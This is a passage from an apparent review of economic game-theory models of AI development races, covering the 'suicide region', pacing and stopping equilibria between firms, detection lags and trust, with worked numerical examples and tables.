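Only a hostile follower close behind the leader does better by cutting corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise note that a competitor that learns it is far behind may stop competing for the prize, which lowers the risk.

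If a leader with a long lead over a hostile rival slows down, the rival may get close enough to benefit from gambling on risky technology. Stafford and colleagues add that a frustrated follower may in turn push the leader to take more risks. In their model, the danger falls again if the follower catches up completely. With moderate enmity, the follower doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up, so the shared risk is lower while it is still behind. A leader deciding how much of its lead to give up would therefore need to know how hostile its follower is, because the same remaining gap could be the safest or the most dangerous.

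Safety work can also backfire if the follower can use it. In the example, a follower close behind with an enmity of 0.5 holds back because the gamble carries a 50% risk of disaster. If the leader's published research cuts that risk to 30%, gambling is worth 0.53 and holding back 0.50, so the follower gambles and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 30%. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. If the research had cut the risk to 5%, the follower would still have gambled, but with little danger. They find that safety research always reduces the danger once the technology is safe enough. Research reaches that point sooner when enmity is high, because a follower that would have gambled anyway now gambles more safely.

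### The "suicide region"

In all of these models, a big enough disaster eventually makes developers more careful. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this doesn't happen in a race for AGI. His model, first published in 2025, uses real-options theory, a branch of finance that values the freedom to delay an investment.

In a model where two players can each deploy AGI, let V be its economic value, π the chance that it is safe, D each player's loss in a disaster, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other's is −(1 − π)D, because it faces the same risk of disaster and wins nothing. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so each player prefers to deploy first whenever V > I/π, however large D is.

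Deploying is profitable in its own right only if V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*, where rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 1,000, the region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 262.5. If the loss from disaster, D, is ten times as large, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 2,512.5.

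Tan's result depends mostly on the assumption that the rival will deploy AGI if the other developer doesn't. He compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy, and leaves out the case in which neither does. That case is worth 0 to both, which is better than an expected loss. Because of this assumption, he considers AGI different from nuclear deterrence. A state that holds its fire in a nuclear standoff survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

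A player may be unsure of that. For V = 100, the table shows the minimum probability the player must assign to the rival deploying for going first to be the better choice.

| Cost of disaster (D) | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys | Deploying is better if the rival's deployment is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −10 | −80 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 0 | 65% |
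| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 0 | 96.5% |

As Tan says, the payoff from deploying first is always 70 higher than the payoff from coming second. But the larger the disaster, the surer a player must be that its rival won't wait to justify racing, so a larger disaster does deter racing when there is some chance of mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues at RAND treat acceleration as a choice and find that mutual caution can last if the shared harm is great enough. Tan accepts that result for the period before a race begins, but in his model the race is already under way and the opponent accelerates by default.

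The cancellation also requires the disaster to be equally likely no matter who deploys or when. If waiting meant that the rival deployed a safer system later, holding back would be the better choice once the probability of disaster fell by more than 70/D, which is 7 percentage points when D is 1,000 and 0.7 points when D is 10,000. A leader's safety slowdown could encourage the follower to hold back, because it makes the leader less likely to deploy early and makes its eventual system safer, but the follower would have to know about the slowdown and believe in it.

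A player that thinks it is more careful than its rivals also has an extra reason to hurry, which Tan calls the *saviour premium* and finds in public statements by Amodei and Musk. The premium is D multiplied by the difference in safety, so this player hurries more as the disaster gets larger. Tan concludes that a limited accident would not stop the race and might accelerate it, unless it led governments to change the payoffs. A follower that trusted its own precautions more than the leader's could likewise speed up when the leader slowed down.

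Waiting may also be worth more than Tan allows. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that rivalry can make firms deploy too early, but can also make them wait too long while they learn from a competitor's experiments. Premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more similar.

Tan argues that the effect of monitoring depends on the size of the gap. If reliable checks show that a rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can ignore competitive pressure and put safety first, even inside the suicide region. Near the end of the race, the same checks are dangerous, because a follower that sees the leader about to deploy may launch an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a shared prize. With V and D at 100 and 1,000, and the other numbers as before, the runner-up would need about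 49% of the prize for deployment to match the two players' joint interest.

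## Models in which firms can stop, pause or resume

In the race models covered so far, each developer chooses its pace once, or the contest ends as soon as somebody wins. Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia instead model two firms that earn profits for as long as no disaster happens. Either firm can change course at any date, and each immediately sees what the other has built. In one paper, a firm can only stop for good. In the other, it can pause and resume, and the safe outcome can begin with the follower catching up.

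### Hazard and discounting

Both papers use two rates to weigh profit against danger. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, an industry has about a 90% chance of surviving one year and a 37% chance of surviving ten. The *discount rate* measures how impatient a firm is. At 5% a year, a firm values $100 due in a year at about $95 today.

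A firm adds the hazard rate to its discount rate when it values future profits. At a discount rate of 5%, a steady profit of 100 a year is worth 2,000 to the firm. With a hazard of 0.1 a year that the profit will be wiped out, it is worth only 667, as if the discount rate were 15%. Ending the hazard would triple the value of the business, so even a firm that cares only about its own profits may want development to stop.

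### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can't restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. It keeps earning from the technology it already has, though a rival that continues will reduce those earnings. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

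After its rival has stopped, a firm should keep developing as long as the percentage gain in future profits from a little more development exceeds the risk of destroying them. For example, it should continue if another month would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of destroying them. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits.

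Suppose both firms are level and have reached the point where this rule has a firm stop. If one stops, the other would be in the best position to continue, with its rival standing still, but the extra profit would no longer cover the hazard, so it stops at once. The first firm can foresee this, so it loses nothing by stopping first, whereas going on would mean more hazard and a rival that might keep improving. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology never goes beyond this ceiling in equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to three or more firms, since each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and that the last one left will want to stop too.

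If a firm stops before the ceiling, its rival still gains more from pulling ahead than it risks, so the rival passes the stopped firm and stops later, but never beyond the ceiling. The same rival can match, rather than overtake, a leader that stops late.

In the model, the technology also advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. A rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress and may increase it, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

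In one of the paper's examples, each firm's market share depends on how its technology compares with its rival's, and the market's value to a firm grows with the firm's own technology. With time measured in years, further development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8 a year when the firms are level. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 a year, reaching 0.8 at the ceiling of about 3.5 years. A monopolist would stop after about 1.9 years. If one firm stopped at 2.5 years, the other would continue until about 3.0.

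In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, the firms stop together at the ceiling. If market share depends much more steeply on relative capability, one firm stops earlier and the other continues a little further. Matching in this example is immediate and complete, but very late. The formulas imply a 78% chance of disaster before the firms reach the ceiling, compared with 44% for the monopolist. Firms that count only their own lost profits will accept a large risk of disaster in exchange for fast growth, even when they coordinate perfectly.

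The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a powerful system stays dangerous after everyone has stopped building. A firm then faces the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so only the *increase* in hazard from continuing gives it a reason to stop. If the hazard is severe but no longer rising, it gives firms no reason to stop. A uniformly higher hazard even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10%, two equally advanced firms would never reach a ceiling.

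They also conjecture that if the second-placed firm's technology adds to the danger, a firm that stops makes the race safer for the one still running, which might then run longer. If firms can restart, the ceiling no longer applies, because the proof assumes that stopping is permanent. Threats to resume could then prolong a race or enforce an earlier stop.

### Pausing until the rival is level

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms resume development after a pause. Each firm has a capability, A, and can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no hazard while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rises or stays the same as the firm gets further above the threshold. A system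 above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause until the threshold catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit per unit of time is

e^(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is greater than β. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that is 0.1 ahead earns about 35% more than its rival, and both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

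Under the *pacing strategy*, the follower races until it draws level, and the leader chooses when to wait for it. If the leader is on the safety threshold, it waits by moving at speed g and staying on the threshold. If it is above the threshold, it waits by pausing completely. Once the firms are level on the threshold, both move at speed g. If one breaks away, the other becomes the follower and races after it.

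Whether this holds depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual, changing hazard does. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs.

When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is the only equilibrium, so permanent pacing is impossible. If both firms race instead of pacing, their speed rises by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Because this gain exceeds the hazard, each firm prefers a race, and either can always bring one about by racing.

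When the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. If its rival races regardless, the leader would gain (1 − g)α in profit growth by racing as well. Because the hazard is higher than that gain, the leader does better to spend at least some time on the threshold, even though its lead shrinks.

Between the two cutoffs, there is one equilibrium in which both firms pace and another in which both race. Each firm prefers to pace if its rival paces and to race if its rival races.

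### A worked example

The paper's example falls between the cutoffs. It sets α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, at a rate chosen to make the effective hazard 0.9. The leader starts on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to speed 0.5 while the follower races at 1, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

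Payoffs are multiples of the leader's rate of profit at the start. A constant profit with no danger would be worth 1/3.

If both firms race from the beginning, the leader keeps its lead and its expected payoff is 0.3448. If the leader instead slows until the follower catches up, and both then race, its expected payoff is 0.3396. This is about 1.5% lower because the short safe period is worth less to the leader than the lead it gives up. The leader should therefore not slow against a rival that always races.

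If the leader slows in exactly the same way but the follower paces once it is level, the leader's payoff is 0.3699, about 7% more than from racing, and the hazard stays at zero for good. Until the firms draw level, an observer could not tell this case from the failed slowdown, because in both the leader gives up the same lead and the follower runs at full speed.

The safest outcome in the model is therefore still possible if the follower catches up. A leader that starts racing again because it takes the shrinking gap as proof that its slowdown has failed would end an equilibrium that both firms prefer. The outcome depends on what the follower does once it draws level. At that point, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing only 0.3448. But the follower will pace only if it expects the leader to do the same. If it expects the leader to race for ever, its best response is to race.

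The same formulas show why the follower doesn't match the slowdown at once. If it did, and stayed in second place permanently, 0.1 behind, its future would be worth 0.4 times its initial rate of profit. By catching up first, it gets 0.469. The leader would prefer immediate matching, which would be worth 0.4 to it, compared with 0.3699 if it waits for the follower to catch up.

Slowing is worth more than racing if the leader thinks the follower is at least 17% likely to pace once it has caught up. In the assurance game with a 50% chance of disaster, the threshold was 80%. It is lower here because the leader can start racing again as soon as the follower does, so it loses only its 0.1 lead if it misjudges the follower.

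Changing only the effective hazard moves the example into the other two regions.

| Effective hazard | Both race throughout | Leader slows, follower paces once level | Leader slows, follower races throughout | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4167 | 0.3699 | 0.3791 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3699 | 0.3396 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.2857 | 0.3699 | 0.3072 | Pacing only |

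In the top row, the leader prefers racing whatever the follower does. In the bottom row, the leader does better by slowing, even if the follower never slows. In Tan's suicide region, the result is the opposite when danger is high, because the rival brings the same risk of disaster whether or not the other player holds back. In this model, the follower adds no danger until it passes the safety threshold, so both firms are safe while the leader slows and the gap closes.

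These numbers don't describe the AI industry. A discount rate of 3 per unit of time means the units are long. If one unit is five years, the leader is six months ahead, the follower needs a year to catch up, and the firms discount the future at a very high 60% a year. At a more ordinary 10%, a unit would last thirty years and the leader would be three years ahead.

### Why a longer lead can make waiting less attractive

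In this model, a leader with a longer lead loses more by slowing, because it can reach the lasting safe outcome only after its whole lead has gone. In Armstrong and colleagues' race and in the patent-race example, by contrast, a long lead lets the leader slow with little loss. In the worked example, slowing with a lead of 0.2 is worth 0.3534 if the follower matches the leader's pace after catching up. With a lead of 0.3 it is worth 0.3444, just less than racing. The general proof shows that widening the gap never makes a leader that prefers to race prefer to wait.

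The models disagree because they value a lead differently. In a race with a finish line, a lead is only useful for finishing first, so the leader can give up any part of it that it doesn't need. If profits are ongoing, the whole lead earns money now. A real leader probably values its lead for both reasons, so neither model settles whether a longer lead makes a leader more or less willing to slow down.

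The leader's choice also depends on its starting position relative to safety. If it is already far above the threshold, waiting would be so long and dangerous that it never stops racing. If it is slightly above, it may race briefly and then pause. A leader that speeds up just before slowing down may therefore still be sincere about the slowdown, although speeding up does increase the danger.

### Patience, safety progress and risk

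Fudenberg and Koh prove that patience, faster safety progress and a higher hazard each make pacing easier to sustain and racing harder.

Patience matters when the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, because the worst danger then lies in the future and an impatient firm largely ignores it. In the worked example, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Raising the rate to 7 lowers the effective hazard to about 0.47, which makes pacing impossible. A leader that needs quick revenue to repay its investors may therefore be harder to draw into pacing than one with secure funding. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as the firms pass the threshold, patience has no effect on the cutoffs.

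Firms that pace themselves by keeping to the threshold give up less speed when safety advances faster. Suppose the firms' maximum speed is 1 and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9. If safety advances at 0.05, only racing is possible. At 0.5 both racing and pacing are possible, and at 0.8 only pacing is. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress can't always rule out racing. When safety advances at nearly the firms' maximum speed, racing firms pull away from it only slowly, so the danger takes a long time to build. If the hazard grows gently enough, racing remains an equilibrium however close the speed of safety progress comes to 1.

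A higher hazard favours pacing because racing becomes worth less while pacing on the threshold carries no hazard at all.

The profit function also affects the cutoffs. Like Askell and colleagues, the Harvard economist Jason Furman sees no finish line in AI competition. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he adds that users can easily switch between ChatGPT and Claude. Both points fit a model of continuing profits better than one with a single prize. He also compares AI models to cars whose top speed keeps rising, which matters to racing drivers but hardly to anyone else. If he is right, α should fall as systems improve. When α is cut from 2 to 1.5 in the worked example, pacing is the only one of the two equilibria that remains. Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system may not be good enough. Firms that depend on those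 customers would have a stronger reason to race.

### The threat of renewed racing

In the pacing strategy, a firm chooses its speed based only on current capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to the whole history of the race, so a firm can punish a rival for breaking an informal agreement. Under a *grim trigger*, both firms pace until either one departs from the path, and then both race forever.

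A threat like this works only if the firm would carry it out. In the middle region it would, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. In the worked example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the values are the same as before, so a firm that breaks away from joint pacing gets 0.3448 instead of 0.4. No credible punishment is harsher, because mutual racing gives each firm its lowest payoff in any equilibrium.

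Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard whose ceiling is no higher than the upper cutoff. They show that the grim trigger can then sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level the two will reach. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions, as long as a firm's own progress keeps raising its profits by at least some minimum proportion. With the exponential profits used above, the condition is that the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff. The threat therefore keeps firms pacing only when they already prefer joint pacing to joint racing, which they don't when the danger is low.

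A leader's announced slowdown may therefore work better if it is conditional. If the leader promises to pace whatever happens, the follower loses its reason to pace once it draws level, but it keeps that reason if the leader promises to pace only as long as the follower does and to race otherwise. This threat, a grim trigger, is dangerous because firms cannot return to pacing once it is set off, whether by a real breach or a misunderstanding. The pacing strategy itself includes a milder rule, under which firms that have raced can return to pacing once they are level and not too far above the threshold.

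Cooperation between firms need not be safe, either. In a version with constant hazard, patient firms can both earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns racing ahead of the safety threshold. This requires the sum of the discount rate and the hazard to be less than α, so that a firm's expected profits grow during its own risky turn. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, but firms that do could keep such an agreement faithfully while repeatedly exposing everyone else to danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* counts a disaster only as the end of the firms' profits, and notes that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the wider loss.

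Even without an understanding between the firms, a firm that pauses is partly protected, because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster and so has a reason to limit how far it goes ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh repeat this argument backwards through time to find a minimum payoff that each firm must get in every equilibrium. From that they derive a limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, which holds if safety advances at more than half the firms' top speed and the discount rate is above α. But when the danger is low and firms discount the future heavily, the firms race forever in every equilibrium that starts with them level on the threshold.

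All these results assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately and trusts the other firm to act rationally. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms see each other's capability late or doubt each other's rationality.

### Two firms, a known hazard and equal speed

The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers only two. A third firm would complicate the catch-up. Suppose one follower is 0.1 behind and another 0.2. With g at 0.5, the first draws level after 0.2 units of time and the second after 0.4. The first would have to hold back while the second was still racing, and then all three would have to pace. If any of them raced on, the other two could start racing again. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on fragmented industries suggests a similar difficulty, although firms in their model choose only once.

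Firms in these models have to agree on the odds of disaster and on how far safety has advanced, but they don't have to know exactly where disaster lies. A constant hazard can represent a danger point hidden somewhere ahead, much like the unknown threshold in Polborn's model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, two developers could both intend to stay on the threshold and disagree about where it is.

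Disagreement about the hazard is just as damaging. Suppose the leader puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and the follower puts it at 0.4. Once the follower catches up, it values racing at 0.4167 and pacing at 0.4, so it keeps racing. By its own estimate, the leader then gets 0.3396, the payoff of a failed slowdown, even though the follower acted rationally. A follower might learn something about the hazard from the leader's decision to slow, but neither model includes this, because the firms in both know the hazard from the start.

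In the model, both firms have the same top speed of 1, so a follower never gains on a leader that races and always catches one that paces. Real followers depend more on the leader's progress, and ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the slipstream of the American ones. Such a follower would take longer to catch a leader that had slowed, and it would lose the benefit of following if it tried to overtake, which makes overtaking less of a threat.

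A slower follower can weaken the leader's reason to wait. If the follower in the worked example could reach a speed of only 0.7, and still paced once it drew level, slowing would be worth 0.378 to the leader and racing 0.376. Slowing would lose almost all of its advantage because a leader that raced would pull further ahead instead of just keeping its distance. A faster follower would make the leader more willing to wait, because the leader would lose its lead even if it raced.

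The models also hold the rate of safety progress fixed, whatever the firms do. A leader that slows by moving staff and computing to safety work presumably raises g, at least a little. That would shorten the wait and let pacing last under a wider range of conditions, so the worked example probably understates the leader's gain from this kind of slowdown. A leader that only delays a release or leaves its machines idle does not get this benefit.

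## How much rivals can see of each other's capabilities

In the pacing model, each firm sees the other's capability at every moment. Real developers see their rivals' products and announcements, and learn a little more from people who change jobs. Models differ on whether knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, developers that know each other's capabilities can end up taking the most risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can often hold back together only because each would notice if the other stopped holding back.

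Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what developers can observe about each other, which may include the size of the capability gap and whether a rival has changed pace. In a one-shot model, only information about the gap matters, because developers choose simultaneously and cannot react to each other. A follower that learns the gap is small knows that a modest cut in its precautions would put it in front. When developers choose repeatedly, they can also observe each other's pace, so a follower can respond to a slowdown by slowing down too, and the leader can speed up again if the follower doesn't.

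### Knowing the size of the gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine what happens when two states in a race for a dangerous technology learn each other's capabilities. The rules are those of the earlier one-shot race, with luck added. A state whose score is higher than its rival's by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. At m = 6, a score advantage of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and an advantage of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

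When capabilities are public, the most dangerous pairing is two developers that know they are exactly level. If one of them cuts its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, where m is decisiveness. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is its enmity. But it already had an even chance of winning, and would now win with a riskier system, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 2/(me). With an enmity of 0.9, both developers are completely safe if decisiveness is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at a decisiveness of 6 and to 0.11 at 20. Knowing that a rival is close therefore leads to drastic safety cuts only when a small cut greatly improves the odds of winning.

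Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. In one example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge is riskier when decisiveness is below about 6, and public knowledge is riskier above that. As in the earlier race, the danger comes largely from weak states that gamble when capabilities are private, and from near ties when they are public. Weak states would stop gambling if they could see that they were far behind, and luck makes near ties much less dangerous. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is always at least as safe as one with private knowledge.

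So it matters how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still looking for an idea that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed so much that the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily on speed. Building a larger language model by known methods looks more like the bomb project in 1942 than in 1939, though nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. If that is right, telling a close follower exactly how close it is would be risky.

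The paper's historical cases support the theory less firmly. In October 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the build-up to private knowledge, and think that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented it. But in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. They classify this case as a small gap under public knowledge. Both cases involve the same rivals at the same time, so the explanation depends on how large each gap looked from Washington, and a visible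 Soviet lead in missiles might have caused just as much haste.

They also cite two cases of restraint. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, and most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers don't try to catch up. No leader slowed down in any of the four cases, so none of them directly shows how a follower responds when a leader does.

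### Racing behind a rival's back

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect information to play a different role when rivals can make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its pacing model in which firms respond to each other after a delay. Each firm keeps a new AI model in-house for a fixed time, L, before releasing it. Its rival learns of the AI model only on release, and only released models earn profits or create danger. L is therefore the *detection lag*, the time it takes rivals to learn that a developer has changed pace.

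Suppose two level firms are pacing on the safety threshold, and each will race for ever if it sees the other break away. One of them secretly starts to race. For a time L its rival sees nothing and continues to pace. When the rival finally reacts, the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress. It keeps that lead for good, because from then on both firms race at the same speed. A longer lag means a bigger lead and makes cheating more attractive. Pacing survives if the lag is no longer than L*, the value at which cheating and pacing are worth the same:

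B(L*) = P(0).

B(L) is the value of cheating when the lag is L, and P(0) is the value of pacing forever. Both are multiples of the firm's rate of profit at the time the first model built by cheating comes out.

Take the numbers from the earlier worked example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5), but with a constant hazard of 0.7 above the safety threshold. This lies between the two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40, and cheating is worth

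B(L) = (1 − exp(−2.2L))/2.2 + exp(−2.2L)/2.7.

The first term is the cheat's profit while the rival's released models are still improving at the pacing speed, and the second is the cheat's profit once the rival's racing shows in its products. Cheating would be worth 0.37 if the rival noticed at once, which is less than pacing is worth, and 0.45 if the rival never noticed. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.20, when the cheat's lead is about 0.1.

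One unit of time here is how long a firm at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. In this example, one unit of capability multiplies a firm's profits by about 7 if its rival stands still and by 2.7 if its rival keeps up. The model doesn't specify how many months adding one unit takes. If it takes five years, as in the earlier illustration, L* is about a year. If it takes one year, L* is about ten weeks, but firms then discount the future at an absurd 300% a year. The L* value of 0.20 is therefore not a forecast for AI companies, and the way L* changes with the danger is more informative.

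| Hazard per unit of time | Hazard per year, if a unit is five years | Longest lag, L* | L* in months, if a unit is five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 37 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | no limit | no limit |

If the hazard is below 0.5, pacing fails however quickly firms detect each other's moves. At 1 or above, pacing can last however slow detection is, because a firm would gain nothing by breaking away even if its rival never noticed and kept pacing. Between those values, detection speed matters, and a modest disagreement about the danger changes the tolerable lag by years. More patient firms can tolerate a longer lag. At a hazard of 0.7, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the longest tolerable lag, L*, to 0.32, and raising the rate from 3 to 5 cuts L* to 0.11. Racing by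 both firms is also an equilibrium at any lag.

The calculation starts with two firms that are level, but it also matters to a leader considering slowing down. That leader would give up its lead in the hope that the follower will pace itself after catching up. If the follower can secretly keep racing while appearing to pace itself, the leader has less reason to slow down.

The lag also hides real slowdowns. Suppose a leader releases each model six months after finishing it, then pauses training for four months without telling anyone. Its rivals see new models arrive on schedule for six months, followed by a four-month gap. A rival that responded to the gap by slowing down would start two months after the leader had resumed training.

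*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, work inside the company. The paper may understate the need for this because it assumes that an unreleased AI system earns its owner nothing. A real developer can use one to write code and speed up its own research, which makes a hidden lead more valuable. However, the paper also assumes that an unreleased system can't cause a disaster, and cheating would be less attractive if it could.

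### Doubting that the rival will stop

A leader can avoid some of the delay by announcing its slowdown, but only if the follower believes the announcement. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models both slow news and distrust, and assumes that stopping is final. When a firm stops, its rival finds out after a random delay. Until then, the rival doesn't know whether the firm is still developing or has stopped.

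Their example assumes an extreme danger, with disaster arriving after one unit of time on average if the race continues. The discount rate is 0.1, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25. In total discounted profits, each firm gets 10 times its current rate of profit if both stop now, and 1.18 times that rate if they race until disaster.

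Suppose first that each firm is certain the other would stop on hearing that it had stopped. Stopping first is then better than racing for ever if the news takes less than 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, even though at a 15-unit delay the rival has only about a 1-in-16 chance of hearing it before disaster strikes. If the news is slower, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms could still stop together. The news must travel faster if firms are more impatient or gain more from developing, and can travel more slowly if the hazard is higher.

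Faster news prevents the endless race, but a smaller problem remains because each firm wants to stop second. The second firm keeps developing until it hears that the first has stopped, and because stopping is final, it keeps the resulting advantage permanently. With an average delay of 0.1 units, the payoff from stopping second is about 0.6 higher than from stopping first. But every further 0.1 units that both spend racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.7, so neither should wait long. Fudenberg and Koh prove, under fairly general conditions, that once news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot past the safe stopping point shrinks in proportion to the delay.

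Distrust is more damaging. Now let each firm suspect that its rival may never stop, whatever it hears. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a sane rival that considered the danger negligible would behave in the same way. They find three zones of trust:

- When trust is low, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- When trust is intermediate, firms that are willing to stop may all do so immediately, or may race for ever. Neither wants to go first, so each stops only if it expects the other to stop at the same moment.
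- When trust is high, going first is worthwhile, and two willing firms are less likely to race for ever the more they trust each other.

The boundaries between these zones depend on how quickly firms learn about each other. The table gives the value of each choice to a firm that thinks there is an 8% chance its rival is willing to stop.

| Choice | Average delay of 4 units | Average delay of 1 unit | Average delay of 0.25 units |
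|---|---|---|---|
| Race for ever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop now, when a willing rival also stops now | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Race until news arrives that the rival has stopped | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Stop first, when a willing rival stops on hearing | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.31 |

At a delay of 4, waiting for confirmation is too dangerous, so two willing firms can both stop at once. At a delay of 1, waiting is the better choice, but if both firms wait, neither stops and the race continues until disaster. Better detection has therefore removed the only form of cooperation that worked at the longer delay. At a delay of 0.25, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow quickly, so stopping first is better than racing forever. For this level of trust, cooperation fails when the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, and is possible when it is shorter or longer.

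Even when news travels fast, two firms that are both willing to stop may race forever. In the model, the chance of this can be as high as 56% at a delay of 0.25 if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing at 8%. If each put it at one in six, the limit would fall to 11%. If a firm puts it below about 5%, even instant news would not be enough to make that firm stop.

These levels of trust are much lower than in the assurance game, where a follower had to be more than 80% sure of the leader. Here a few per cent can be enough because racing is worth only about an eighth as much as stopping together. Firms would need more trust if the hazard were smaller. The result also depends on stops being final. If a firm could restart, it would lose less by stopping first, but its rival would have less reason to follow because news of a stop would prove less.

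### What a follower can see in practice

Anyone can test a released model, but almost nobody outside the company can test an internal one. The follower therefore has a good view of the leader's released models and a very poor view of its internal ones, and a different result applies to each case.

| What the follower wants to know | What it can see | Which result applies |
|---|---|---|
| How good the leader's released models are | Almost everything, from the day of release | Emery-Xu and colleagues on public knowledge: a close follower takes more risk if the race is decisive, and a distant one takes less |
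| How good the leader's internal models are | Little, apart from leaks and the leader's own claims | Emery-Xu and colleagues on private knowledge: a follower that thinks itself weak may gamble |
| Whether the leader has paused a training run | An announcement, if there is one, and otherwise a later gap in releases | Fudenberg and Koh on trust if the leader announces the pause, and on slow news if it doesn't |
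| Whether the leader has moved staff and computing to safety | Hints from people who change jobs | Fudenberg and Koh on slow news |
| Whether a rival that agreed to pace is secretly racing | Nothing before release, unless an outside evaluator reports it | *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: pacing lasts only if the lag is below L*, unless the hazard is very high |

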